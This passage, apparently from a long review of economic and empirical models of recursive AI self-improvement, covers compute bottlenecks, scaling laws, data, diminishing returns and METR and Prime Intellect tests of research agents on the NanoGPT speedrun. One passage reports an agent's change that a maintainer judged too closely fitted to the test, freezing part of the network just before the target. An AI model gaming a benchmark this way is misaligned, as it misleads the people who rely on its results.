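But these problems were small and could be scored quickly and reliably. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of them, the efficiency of the two models they tested roughly halved, although the drop wasn't statistically significant with so few problems. Nobody ran experiments near frontier scale, so the results don't refute the skeptics' main point.

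### When human judgement is the weak link

Even with all the chips it wanted, a lab could still be held up by how fast its researchers work. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, notes that computers invert matrices very quickly, but people must still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. *TasteVal* leaves out much of that judgement, because Jaffe and Sherburn chose the problems. They also found that the strongest human experts first measured how much results varied by chance, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check for this variation. None of the 540 AI submissions they classified contained a truly new component, but neither did any of the human ones.

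Paradigm drew on work about weak links in automation for the game, most likely *Past Automation and Future A.I.: How Weak Links Tame the Growth Explosion* (2026), by Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti. Paradigm thanks Tonetti for feedback on the game.

Jones and Tonetti divide the economy's work into tasks that are complements, with a σ of 0.3 between them. Within each task, people and machines are perfect substitutes, and a firm switches to machines once they become cheaper. The gain builds gradually after the switch, because machines improve at least three percentage points a year faster than people do. But total output still depends on the tasks people perform, which improve slowly.

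Software accounts for about 2% of American GDP. Jones and Tonetti calculate that GDP would rise by less than 2% if software became infinitely productive at everything it does now, and by only 18% if cognitive work worth a third of GDP did. These figures hold the output of all other tasks fixed, so they exclude anything the freed workers could produce elsewhere.

In the full model, automation also speeds up the discovery of ideas, which leads to more automation. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% by 2040 and income becomes infinite around 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. Even the explosive case takes decades, because the last weak links have to be automated first.

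The draft is preliminary, and its measure of past automation is shaky. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool which tasks firms had automated each year, and they call this measurement "heroic." If the true rate of automation was half as high, the lower bound on the machines' annual advantage across private business falls from 3.6 percentage points to 0.1. They also assume that producing ideas involves the same mix of tasks as producing everything else. AI research happens almost entirely on computers, so its last weak links might disappear much sooner than those of a kindergarten or a building site.

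Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, applies the same reasoning to AI research alone. Suppose AI can do a share α of research tasks, and people have to do the rest. However much work the AI does, research effort can't exceed

*L* × (1−α)^(−1/(1−σ))

where *L* is now the human staff alone and σ is the elasticity between tasks. If σ is 0.5, the ceiling is four times the original effort when AI can do half the tasks, and 100 times when it can do 90%. The ceiling rises this fast partly because people move to the tasks that still need them. With half the tasks left, each gets twice as many people.

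Tadepalli estimates from the growing length of tasks that AI can complete that this ceiling is probably rising fast enough to allow an explosion. The estimated return on this side of the model is 3.45, above the required 1, but the 95% interval starts at 0.60. The model deliberately leaves out experimental compute, so a lab could meet this condition and still have to wait for chips.

### Experiments that could measure substitution

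In METR's note on the 2026 paper, Whitfill and Cunningham say the evidence for any one bottleneck, including experiments, isn't overwhelming. A lab could get better evidence most directly by giving its teams random amounts of labor and experimental compute, then comparing their progress. Randomizing would remove a weakness of the four-lab data, where prices, staff and model sizes all changed together. Cunningham and colleagues admit this would be expensive. To lower the cost, they suggest using AI labor in place of human labor or, cheaper still, asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

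The survey would have trouble measuring σ. Starting from the balanced lab in the example, doubling labor raises effort by 33% if σ is 0.5 and by 46% if σ is 2, and few managers could guess precisely enough to tell these apart. A tenfold increase in labor separates the two cases far better, raising effort by 82% or 333%, but no lab would hire ten times as many people for a test. A lab could easily run ten times as many AI agents, so AI labor is both the more informative choice and the cheaper one.

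Jaffe and Sherburn have tried something similar on a small scale, by making Claude Opus 5.0 keep thinking between experiments instead of going idle. It became 1.38 times as efficient with compute, but the total cost rose by 53%. This suggests extra thought can replace some experiments, although the 95% interval, from 0.86 to 2.18, includes no improvement. *RSIGym* (2026), a test environment for AI research agents, would allow the opposite experiment. It charges an agent for generating data, training models and evaluating them, so a researcher can change the agent's budget and keep everything else fixed.

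Ho and Whitfill propose giving human researchers random compute budgets to see how much they can discover with less compute. They also want to test whether algorithms that work in small training runs keep working in large ones, which would show whether labs need near-frontier experiments. But a full test would require a frontier-scale training run, which very few organizations can afford.

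## Training compute, data and the scale at which algorithms pay off

A training run uses computing power and text to produce a model. The model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, start with random values. In the first stage, pretraining, the model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a passage, and the training program adjusts the parameters to make the correct token more likely. A number called the loss measures the model's errors and falls as its predictions improve. In post-training, the lab then teaches the model to follow instructions and complete tasks.

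Training a model with *N* parameters on *D* tokens takes about six calculations per parameter per token:

*T* ≈ 6*ND*

With a fixed budget, a lab that doubles the size of its model therefore has to halve the amount of text.

### Splitting a training budget

Until 2022, labs used most of their extra compute to train bigger models. They were following Kaplan and colleagues, who had advised in 2020 that a lab with ten times the compute should make its model 5.5 times as large but use only 1.8 times the data. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) found, after training more than 400 models, that model size and data should grow in equal proportion, each by a factor of about 3.2 for ten times the compute.

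One of their methods was to fit a formula to the results:

loss = *e* + *a*/*N*^α + *b*/*D*^β

The constant *e* is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because text is not fully predictable. The next term is the extra loss from too few parameters, and the last is the extra loss from too little data. Compute is best split between model size and data when shifting it either way would not lower the total loss.

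Hoffmann and colleagues tested this on the budget of Gopher, a DeepMind model that took 5.76 × 10^23 calculations to train. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens of text. They estimated that the best model for that budget would have 67 billion parameters and 1.5 trillion tokens, so they trained one close to it, Chinchilla. With a corrected version of their constants, the formula gives these losses:

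| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Loss from limited size | Loss from limited data | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.050 | 0.132 | 2.000 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.974 |

Most of Gopher's avoidable loss came from a lack of data. Chinchilla's avoidable loss was 14% lower, although the two models' total losses were close because each includes 1.817 that no model can remove. Chinchilla also scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, compared with Gopher's 60.0%. By the same formula, a lab that split its compute well between model size and training data could have matched Gopher's loss with about half as much compute, which would have doubled algorithmic efficiency, *A*, without a new kind of network.

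The corrected constants come from *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024), which reconstructed 240 of the training runs from a published figure. The original formula implied about 70 tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla had used 20 and the original work's other two methods also gave about 20. The program that fitted the formula had stopped too early. *Chinchilla Scaling* refitted it and got about 20 as well, so the practical advice to use about 20 tokens per parameter still held even though the published constants were wrong.

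Labs no longer follow that advice closely. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss only for a fixed training budget. A lab also has to pay to run the model afterward, and a smaller model trained on more text is cheaper to run. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) estimate that the most advanced models are trained at up to 100 times the Chinchilla ratio.

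As a result, labs need even more text. At the Chinchilla ratio, a model with a trillion parameters already needs about 21 trillion tokens, and every hundredfold increase in compute requires ten times the data.

### Algorithms that need large training runs

In 2024, Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that better algorithms made language models 22,000 times as efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to find out which inventions were responsible in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They took a small modern model, swapped one component at a time for an older version, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. No single swap raised the compute needed by as much as a factor of two.

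The improvements also overlapped. Four changes to the Transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, together made it only 1.33 times as efficient, compared with the 3.55 times expected from multiplying their separate effects. Gundlach and colleagues added other researchers' estimates for inventions they couldn't test, but could still explain a gain of less than a hundredfold in small models.

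They then compared designs across a range of sizes. Before the Transformer appeared in 2017, many language models were long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), which read text one token at a time and carry a summary forward. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a Transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. On the fitted curves, each tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute roughly doubles the Transformer's advantage.

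Gundlach and colleagues extended the curves to the training budgets of 2023:

| Change | Estimated gain at 2023 budgets | Does the gain grow with compute? |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to Transformers | 352 times | Yes |
| From Kaplan's split to Chinchilla's | 3.7 times | Yes, at large scales |
| All other changes they counted | 2.6 times | Treated as constant |

The better split matters more in large runs because Kaplan's advice was reasonable for small models but got worse as budgets grew. The three gains multiply to about 3,360, or 2.1 times a year. Ho and colleagues estimated 22,000, which is 6.5 times larger.

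Cunningham and colleagues summarize the finding as progress of 1.5 times a year at small scale and 2.5 times a year at the frontier. Over ten years, the small-scale rate compounds to 58 times and the frontier rate to about 9,500 times. The latest version of the Gundlach paper supports a slightly lower frontier rate, but the rate is still higher for large runs than for small ones.

The frontier figure depends on a very long extrapolation. The largest models in the experiments had fewer than 30 million parameters, and Ho objects to "heroically extrapolating out five orders of magnitude" in *The least understood driver of AI progress* (Epoch AI, 2026). If the gap between the two slopes were a quarter smaller or larger, the total gain could be anywhere from 485 to 35,860 times, even if the curves still matched the measured results at small scale. Researchers have also spent years learning to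 scale up Transformers and much less time on LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might have done better.

Some evidence suggests that scale matters even more than Gundlach and colleagues estimated. They assumed a constant twofold gain from mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each token. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies in which this gain grows with compute, one estimating a sevenfold gain at 10^22 calculations and the other a 20-fold gain at 10^20. The two estimates differ widely, but both are well above twofold.

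Treating algorithmic efficiency as a single number can also mislead, because measured progress depends on the baseline. Suppose a lab trains the same mixture-of-experts Transformer every year with a growing budget. Its algorithms seem to improve by about 63% a year compared with LSTMs, but their advantage over an ordinary Transformer stays fixed at a factor of two. The lab could therefore report years of rapid algorithmic progress when it had only bought more chips to run the same algorithm.

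### What happens if compute stops growing

Forecasters often assume that algorithms and training compute simply multiply:

*C* = *A* × *T*

Under this formula, algorithms that are ten times as efficient are worth as much as ten times the chips, however few chips the lab has. In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues contrast it with an extreme case in which algorithms pay off only in large enough runs:

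*C* = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*

Here min(*A*, *T*) means whichever of the two is smaller. The table compares the formulas in arbitrary units.

| Algorithmic efficiency, *A* | Training compute, *T* | Capabilities if *C* = *A* × *T* | Capabilities if *C* = min(*A*, *T*) × *T* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 | 40 | 40 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 20,000 | 400 |

The formulas agree until *A* reaches 10. After that, a hundredfold improvement in algorithms adds nothing in the extreme case, because the lab's training runs are too small to use it. When the lab then doubles its compute, capabilities quadruple, because it gets the usual benefit of a larger run and can also use twice as much of its stock of algorithms.

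This would break the core feedback loop. Algorithms that are 1% better make the AI 1% more capable while *A* is below *T*, but no more capable once *A* passes *T*. The loop's strength then drops to zero, leaving only the self-feedback. That is normally below 1, so progress would slow down even if the lab's AI researchers were far better than any person.

The game also includes scale-dependent progress, though it may take a different form. Wang and Robinson think their warning about shortages applies especially if algorithms keep depending on scale.

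Cunningham and colleagues write that Gundlach's team showed "conclusively" that *C* = *A* × *T* is wrong for AI so far. This is fair for the switch to Transformers, since the two slopes differed in the experiments themselves. But the scale dependence of past progress looks much milder than in the extreme case. Forethought's notes on scale-dependent algorithms use figures from an earlier version of the Gundlach paper to estimate that efficiency doubled about every 7 months from 2017 to 2025 as budgets grew. In runs fixed at 10^18 calculations, it would have doubled about every 13 months, roughly half the speed, although nearly all of the progress at that fixed scale came from the single switch to Transformers.

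Halving the speed of progress could still prevent an explosion. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) points out that it would halve the estimated return to research, which has to exceed 1 for progress to accelerate once AI does the research. A return of 1.5, for instance, would fall to 0.75.

Cunningham and colleagues also answer their own extreme case. Labs may have developed algorithms that suit large runs because they expected to have more compute every year. A lab that knew it would never get more chips would have little reason to look for such algorithms, and couldn't test them anyway. It would look for ways to get more out of small runs, as academic labs already do to some extent. Economists call it directed technical change when the direction of invention responds to what is scarce or profitable. If AI researchers can redirect their work this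 way, rapid self-improvement might be possible on a fixed stock of chips.

The evidence for this reply is mixed. Academics have been short of compute for years, yet the four changes to the Transformer that Gundlach and colleagues tested together gave only a 1.33-fold gain in small models. But GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, and people still made training a model that good 700 times faster, so large efficiency gains don't always require larger runs. Some of that gain may have come from better text, which a lab can't necessarily get by asking an AI to improve its algorithms.

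### Better algorithms or better data?

Beren Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that much of what researchers call algorithmic progress comes from better data. They usually calculate algorithmic progress as the improvement left over after accounting for compute, so it includes any gain from data. In his best example, he compares Meta's Llama 2 with Alibaba's later Qwen3, which performs far better even though he considers their designs and training methods practically identical. He attributes almost all of the difference to Qwen3's larger set of training text, which matches the tested tasks much more closely.

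Millidge says he is arguing from experience, without detailed evidence. He proposed a direct test, training old and new designs on old and new data with the same compute. Patel and Han ran a version of it in 2026, training small models on combinations of public training recipes and public text collections, with one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025. With 10^19 calculations, the newest data made training 12.0 times as efficient and the newest recipe made it 3.7 times as efficient. The gains were mostly independent, so a lab could get most of the benefit of new data with an old recipe.

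This is good evidence for Millidge's claim about small models, but the same may not be true of frontier models. Small models have little capacity and benefit from carefully chosen text. A large model can learn from mediocre text too, and strict filtering may leave too little text to train it on. So the advantage from filtering could shrink with scale while the Transformer's advantage grows. Patel and Han also think research on model design mattered mainly because it made enormous training runs possible, which their experiment couldn't measure. They scored models on ten fairly easy question sets, so the results might differ for programming or research.

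Their result doesn't contradict Gundlach and colleagues, who trained every model on the same text and so couldn't detect the benefits of better training data. Both groups found that the recent model design changes they tested gave modest gains in small models.

Cunningham and colleagues offer a more optimistic view, in which better algorithms also ease a lab's data shortage. They cite Ho and colleagues (2024), who argued that most algorithmic progress is "data-augmenting," meaning that it lets a model learn more from the same text. If an algorithm made every token twice as useful, for example, Chinchilla's loss from limited data would fall from 0.075 to 0.058, as if the lab had found another 1.4 trillion tokens.

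Ho has since moved some way toward Millidge's view. In his 2026 article, he thinks that better data and scale-dependent algorithms both played important roles. He finds data the better explanation for the previous year's gains, since training compute hadn't grown much. But he isn't convinced that data accounts for enough of the progress, because some estimates that tried to exclude AI-generated training data still found extremely fast progress.

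Millidge and the 2024 paper could both be right. Better data may account for most past gains, even if future algorithms can get more out of each token. For recursive self-improvement, it matters more whether AI can improve the data. Patel and Han report AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's suggestion that automated researchers could try different filters and see which produce better models. That seems plausible, since they would run the same kind of experiment to test an algorithm. However, most of the collections that Patel and Han tested are selections from the same web crawl, and choosing more carefully from a fixed supply can produce only limited gains.

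### Buying and making new training tasks

Labs are increasingly adding to that supply. In post-training, a model can learn from examples written by experts or from reinforcement learning environments. These are simulated workplaces, such as a copy of a shopping website or a programming project, where the model attempts a task and receives a score. Cunningham and colleagues regard better filtering of web text as a one-time boost, but they think labs could keep buying post-training data and might eventually automate its production.

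Ho writes that OpenAI and Anthropic are already spending billions of dollars on data, including these environments. According to Forethought, OpenAI has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models as training examples, and the startup Mechanize turns real software into difficult tasks for AI. These purchases suggest that labs find the data valuable, but we can't infer from them how much capability another billion dollars would buy. Cunningham and colleagues found hardly any estimates even of total spending.

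Buying data from experts also gets harder as AI catches up with them. Forethought describes a "human-quality ceiling," the best data a lab can get from skilled people and their work. To go beyond it, an AI has to create examples better than any that exist. This may be feasible, because it is often easier to set a hard problem and check the answer than to solve it. An AI could also think about a problem for a long time and then train its successor on the result, but this would use up scarce compute.

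AI-made research would create another problem, a lack of training data about its own discoveries. Current models learned about Transformers from millions of human-written explanations and programs. If an AI invents a replacement, no such material will exist, and a few AI-written papers wouldn't be enough for a model that needs many examples to learn anything well. The AI would have to write a large body of material about its invention or find a way to learn from fewer examples.

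Forethought expects these problems to slow an intelligence explosion but not stop it from accelerating. Suppose successive doublings of capability would have taken 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months. If the data problem makes each doubling take 50% longer, they take 18, 9, 4.5 and 2.25 months, and each is still half as long as the one before.

The weak point is the assumption that the penalty stays the same. Here every step takes 1.5 times as long as it otherwise would. If that multiplier doubled at each step, to 3, 6 and then 12, each doubling of capability would take 18 months and there would be no acceleration. Forethought expects a constant penalty because every new technique arrives without human explanations, so the penalty should be no larger for the tenth technique than for the first. This is more convincing for explanations than for tasks, which may get harder to check as they move further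 beyond what people can do. Forethought also suggests estimating the penalty now by looking at areas where training data is already close to the best human work. If the penalty is large, progress in those areas should have slowed noticeably.

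## Accelerations that stop or stay confined to AI research

AI progress could accelerate by itself for a while and then stop. In its release post, Paradigm describes recursive self-improvement that comes in spurts and ends "long before reaching the physical limits of intelligence," and considers this likely if compute remains a bottleneck. But Cunningham and colleagues show that a growth spurt can end even in a lab with all the chips it needs, if AI gets good at improving some of the lab's algorithms but not others.

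### When AI improves only some of the algorithms

Suppose that training a model takes one unit of compute for pretraining and one for post-training. Let *A*₁ be the efficiency of the pretraining methods and *A*₂ the efficiency of the post-training methods. The two compute costs add up, so overall efficiency, *A*, follows the formula

1/*A* = 1/*A*₁ + 1/*A*₂

When pretraining and post-training each need one unit, the lab needs two units and *A* is 0.50. If AI makes post-training ten times as efficient but doesn't improve pretraining, the lab needs 1.1 units and *A* rises to 0.91. Even if post-training needed no units, the lab would still need one for pretraining, so *A* could never exceed 1.

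The elasticity of overall efficiency, *A*, with respect to post-training efficiency, *A*₂, equals post-training's share of total compute. It starts at 0.5 and falls to 0.09 after the tenfold improvement in *A*₂. This drop weakens the core feedback loop, because better post-training methods make the AI more capable only by raising overall efficiency.

The table shows this imaginary lab going through a spurt. It assumes that post-training research has self-feedback of 0.8, and that each 1% gain in overall efficiency speeds up that research by 2% through more capable AI. The total for post-training therefore starts at 0.8 + 2 × 0.5 = 1.8, above the threshold of 1. Both growth rates are relative to a starting value of 100.

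| Post-training efficiency, *A*₂ | Overall efficiency, *A* | Elasticity of *A* to *A*₂ | Growth rate of *A*₂ | Growth rate of *A* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 100 | 100 |
| 1.5 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 133 | 106 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 209 | 38 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 156 | 3 |

Overall growth peaks at only 6% above its starting rate, when post-training is 1.5 times as efficient as at the start. Post-training keeps accelerating until it is nine times as efficient, but by then it uses so little of the compute that further gains add little to overall growth. If the lab's managers tracked only post-training, they would think progress was still accelerating long after overall progress had begun to slow.

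A lab's gain is limited by how much of the process AI can improve, a limit known as Amdahl's law. If AI improves methods that account for 90% of the compute, the lab can gain at most a factor of ten, or a factor of a hundred at 99%. The lab could accelerate again later if a new model turned out to be good at pretraining research.

Some algorithms also have a ceiling on their efficiency. A kernel is a small program that makes a chip carry out one operation, such as multiplying two matrices. If a lab's kernels already run at 50% of the chip's maximum speed, their speed can at most double. A ceiling of 2 on post-training efficiency would limit the imaginary lab's overall efficiency to 0.67. But many algorithms don't seem to be near a ceiling, as the 700-fold fall in the time needed to train a model like GPT-2 suggests.

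### Low-hanging apples

In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) explain diminishing returns differently. They compare an AI agent, a system that works through a long task by itself, to a robot that picks apples alongside a person. The apples are possible improvements to an algorithm. The robot is cheap and fast, but it can only reach the lower branches.

Let *s* be the share of apples within the robot's reach. If a lab spends *x* on people and *y* on agents, and they find apples at rates *p* and *q*, then

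apples left = *s* exp(−*px* − *qy*) + (1 − *s*) exp(−*px*)

The part with *s* in front counts the low apples, which both people and agents pick, and the rest counts the high apples, which only people can pick.

For example, suppose agents can reach 40% of the apples and find them five times as fast per dollar as people do. With *p* at 1 and *q* at 5 per million dollars, the results are:

| Budget | Share that agents pick alone | Share that people pick alone |
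|---|---|---|
| $200,000 | 25% | 18% |
| $500,000 | 37% | 39% |
| $1 million | 40% | 63% |
| $2 million | 40% | 86% |

This explains why AI research agents can do better than people on a small budget but gain little from a larger one. Doubling the agents' budget from $500,000 to $1 million adds only 3 percentage points, compared with 24 for people, because the agents have already made nearly all the gains they can.

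The lab in this example should spend about its first $196,000 on agents and the rest on people. At that point, spending another dollar on either gets the same number of apples picked. From then on, people pick the same fraction of the remaining apples per dollar as they did before the agents came.

Each new agent gives the lab a one-time jump in progress, whereas in most models of recursive self-improvement, AI speeds up research permanently. Cunningham and Shetty don't expect actual progress to come in such distinct jumps, though, because companies release new models often and human discoveries create new work for agents.

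In another version of the model, the robot eats the apples and grows taller. Its growth is self-sustaining if the apples are dense enough at the height it has reached. If each extra centimeter of reach gives the robot three more apples, and each apple adds half a centimeter, one centimeter of growth leads to another 1.5. Higher up, where there is only one apple per centimeter, it leads to just half a centimeter, and the growth gradually stops. A robot that grows from a dense part of the tree into a sparse one therefore has a growth spurt that ends.

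Nobody knows how dense the apples, or possible improvements, are in AI research. Cunningham and Shetty guess that most of those in pretraining are high up and hard to reach, because a lab can't cheaply tell whether a change will work at scale. Prompts and the software around a model are much easier to improve by trial and error. Their estimates of how far agents could reach in March 2026 are also rough. One passage says about a week of professional work, and another says about a month.

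### A test on a small language model

In July 2026, METR (2026) proposed measuring an agent by its "expenditure horizon," the budget at which agents and people would achieve the same improvement. The agent is the better buy only below that budget. In the invented apple example, the horizon is about $440,000.

METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible on eight chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contestants set 82 records and cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes.

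To estimate the cost of human progress, METR interviewed two of the most prolific contestants, who recalled spending about 142 hours on six records that together made training 9.8% faster. METR also had an AI model estimate the work behind each record, and settled on about 16 hours for a 1% gain. At $150 an hour, that is roughly $2,500. This estimate leaves out the cost of chips and much of the time people spent on the published research and casual conversations that inspired the records.

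The cost of a 1% gain barely rose while training time fell by half. In Jones's model of research, this means β is about zero and self-feedback is about 1, so even a weak core loop would be enough for acceleration. METR doubts that costs would stay so stable over a wider range.

METR then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each, including the cost of chips, to improve on a record from March 2026. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, and their apparent gains disappeared when METR repeated the measurements. The other four had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, making training about 1.5% faster. GPT-5.5 came second, with a horizon of $2,300 and a gain of about 1%. People had put around $250,000 of work into the contest by then, so METR concluded that agents working alone had made little difference to it.

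The agents' cost advantage ran out in the low thousands of dollars, but some models kept improving with more spending. The two oldest models leveled off, while GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 gained roughly the same amount each time their spending doubled. Their returns still diminished steeply, since going from $5,000 to $10,000 gained only about as much as going from $500 to $1,000.

The dollar figures depend heavily on the estimated cost of human work. If a 1% gain from human work costs $1,000, Opus 4.8's horizon falls from $3,300 to $120. If it costs $10,000, the horizon rises to $14,400, more than METR had planned to spend on a run. METR also reports only one run for each model. When the total gain is 1% or 1.5%, one lucky idea could change a model's result a lot, so the ranking of the top two is weak evidence of which is better.

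The starting point probably also made progress harder for the agents. The March code already included improvements made by AI, so some of the easy gains were gone. METR had tried starting from a much older record, but the models seemed to remember how people had later beaten it.

The contest's maintainer thought that about 70% of the two best models' ideas were good enough to adopt. He called one of GPT-5.5's changes, a faster way of loading data, the "coolest one." But he described the agents' work as "mostly fiddling with knobs" and less useful for other models. He would have rejected some changes as too closely fitted to the test, such as one that froze part of the network just before it reached the target.

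### Have newer models gone further?

The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* notes that the July study didn't include the newest models, such as Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5. The company Prime Intellect has tested both on a related contest, where the goal is to reach the target loss in as few training steps as possible. The results can show whether better models get much further, but they can't be used to calculate the models' expenditure horizons.

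An earlier experiment, Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), had shown that agents could beat a human record. Over two weeks in the spring, agents using GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 ran about 10,000 trials, which took about 14,000 hours of chip time. Opus lowered the record from 2,990 steps to 2,930, an improvement of 2%.

Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* tested 18 models in 153 runs. The agents started from a method that took 3,290 steps, and the human record was by then 2,600. Fable 5 got down to 2,726 steps after 8.7 days, closing 82% of the gap to the human record. Opus 4.8 closed 39% and GPT-5.5 only 8%.

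Fable 5 closed 41% of the gap in one day and needed more than seven further days to close another 41%. Its returns diminished, but it was still making progress after more than a week. When it could no longer find single changes that helped, it began testing pairs of changes that were harmful separately but helpful together.

This weakens any claim that agents can't usefully spend more than a few thousand dollars. But the experiment measured how well they could catch up with a known record, which is easier than setting a new one. Prime Intellect also launched several runs for most models and continued the best, which makes the results look better than a typical run would. No run produced a fundamentally new method, even though the agents had no internet access and so couldn't look up the winning entries. Fable 5 seems able to find much harder improvements than earlier models could, but some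 may still be beyond it.

Most researchers work with AI, but the July study didn't measure how they perform with it. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people spent eight hours speeding up a program that trains a model, with help from either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. The Fable group took about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus group achieved in eight. This was a small pilot that compared one AI with another, so it doesn't show how much either one helped. But the result suggests that better models still make a substantial difference to human researchers.

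In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude from METR's tests of public models that the abilities relevant to AI research are growing quickly and becoming harder to measure. METR also examined AI research inside Anthropic. It saw no strong diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Outsiders can't fully check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

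### Narrow and broad capabilities

Paradigm also warns that a "narrow" intelligence explosion might come first, in skills specific to AI research or optimization. An AI that trains language models faster every week might not get much better at running a hospital or negotiating a contract.

Cunningham and colleagues split capabilities in two to model this. Narrow capabilities, *C*₁, help to improve algorithms, and broad capabilities, *C*₂, raise economic output. Only *C*₁ is part of the core feedback loop, so algorithmic efficiency accelerates by itself if

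ε(*Ȧ*, *A*) + ε(*Ȧ*, *C*₁) × ε(*C*₁, *A*) > 1

The growth rate of broad capabilities equals the growth rate of algorithmic quality, *A*, multiplied by the pass-through, ε(*C*₂, *A*). The pass-through is the percentage gain in broad capabilities from 1% better algorithms. If it shrinks fast enough as algorithms improve, broad progress slows down even while algorithmic progress speeds up.

The condition for broad acceleration therefore has an extra term:

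ε(*Ȧ*, *A*) + ε(*Ȧ*, *C*₁) × ε(*C*₁, *A*) + *d* log ε(*C*₂, *A*) / *d* log *A* > 1

This term is the superelasticity, the percentage change in the pass-through when algorithms get 1% better. It is zero if the pass-through stays constant and negative if the pass-through falls.

In a lab where the narrow total is 1.16, each doubling of *A* makes algorithms improve 12% faster. If the pass-through falls by 20% with each doubling, the superelasticity is log₂ 0.8, or about −0.32, and the broad total is 0.84. Each doubling of *A* then slows the growth of broad capabilities by about 11%. If the pass-through starts at 1 and keeps falling this way, broad capabilities can grow at most about 22-fold, even if *A* goes to infinity.

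Cunningham and colleagues' best guess is that the superelasticity is close to zero. They base this on scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which have risen by a fairly constant amount with each doubling of training compute, and they assume that better algorithms work like more compute. Scale-dependent algorithms would break that assumption. The index's benchmarks also consist mostly of questions and tasks that are easy to score, so a stable trend is weak evidence about capabilities that benchmarks don't measure well, which are the ones most likely to lag.

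### Does progress spread from tasks that are easy to check?

The main reason to expect a narrow acceleration first is that much of AI research is easy to check. If a program can score every attempt, an AI can learn from thousands of attempts in training and then search through many more ideas when it is put to work. A lab can time a training run in minutes, but it might take years to find out whether a business strategy was right, and even then people may disagree about why it worked or failed. Cunningham and colleagues add that computers already outperform people at many well-defined optimization tasks.

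METR's tests in November 2026 fit this pattern. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that models were weaker at tasks requiring judgment than at coding. They were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, and when METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the results useful. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that the evidence of faster progress at Anthropic also comes mostly from tasks with clear answers.

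But AI research also includes designing tests of AI, choosing a research direction, and deciding whether a new architecture is worth a training run that costs millions of dollars. If AI stayed bad at the parts of research that are hard to check, those parts would eventually slow the rest, and the narrow acceleration would be brief. If AI got good at them, it would have gained some of the judgment that people need in other jobs, so its capabilities would be less narrow.

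Cunningham and colleagues think even a narrow acceleration might extend to mathematics and most programming, where results are also easy to check. That could lead to solutions to old mathematical puzzles and breakthroughs in computational chemistry, while messier fields progress slowly.

They also consider how a narrow acceleration might become a broad one. A system optimizing only for benchmark scores might discover an algorithm that learns from very few examples and keeps learning during use. It would help with tasks that are hard to check because it would need less data about them. In the model, the pass-through to broad capabilities would rise and the superelasticity would be positive for a time.

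A narrow contest has produced a generally useful method before. Muon, a way of adjusting a model's parameters during training, came out of work on the NanoGPT speedrun in 2024 and cut training time there by 21%. Developers have since used it to train models thousands of times larger, including the trillion-parameter Kimi K2. But people invented Muon, and the agents in METR's and Prime Intellect's experiments haven't found anything comparable.

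## How revenue and efficient inference strengthen the loop

Broad capabilities may do little for AI research, but customers pay for them, and a lab can spend that money on improving its AI. The models so far have held the lab's chips and data fixed. Cunningham and colleagues also draw a diagram in which the lab can buy more of both:

1. More capable AI brings in more money, from customers or investors.
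2. The lab buys chips and data.
3. Some of the chips, and the data, go into training, which makes the next model more capable directly.
4. The other chips run experiments and automated researchers, which find better algorithms and so also improve the next model.
5. The next model brings in still more money.

If revenue from better AI pays for the chips, the chips are part of the loop and only the human staff stays fixed. This changes what counts as self-sustaining acceleration.

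Paradigm hasn't documented where a lab in the game gets its money, or whether better models earn it more.

### A lab's budget and a country's output

The money in this diagram, *Y*, can stand for one company's revenue or a whole country's gross domestic product (GDP). In *Random thoughts while gazing at the misty AI Frontier*, the investor Elad Gil repeats rumors that OpenAI and Anthropic each had revenue of about $30 billion a year, or 0.1% of American GDP. A lab of that size could triple its revenue by adding sales worth 0.2% of GDP, whereas an economy takes decades to triple. The lab could then buy far more chips without pushing up their price much.

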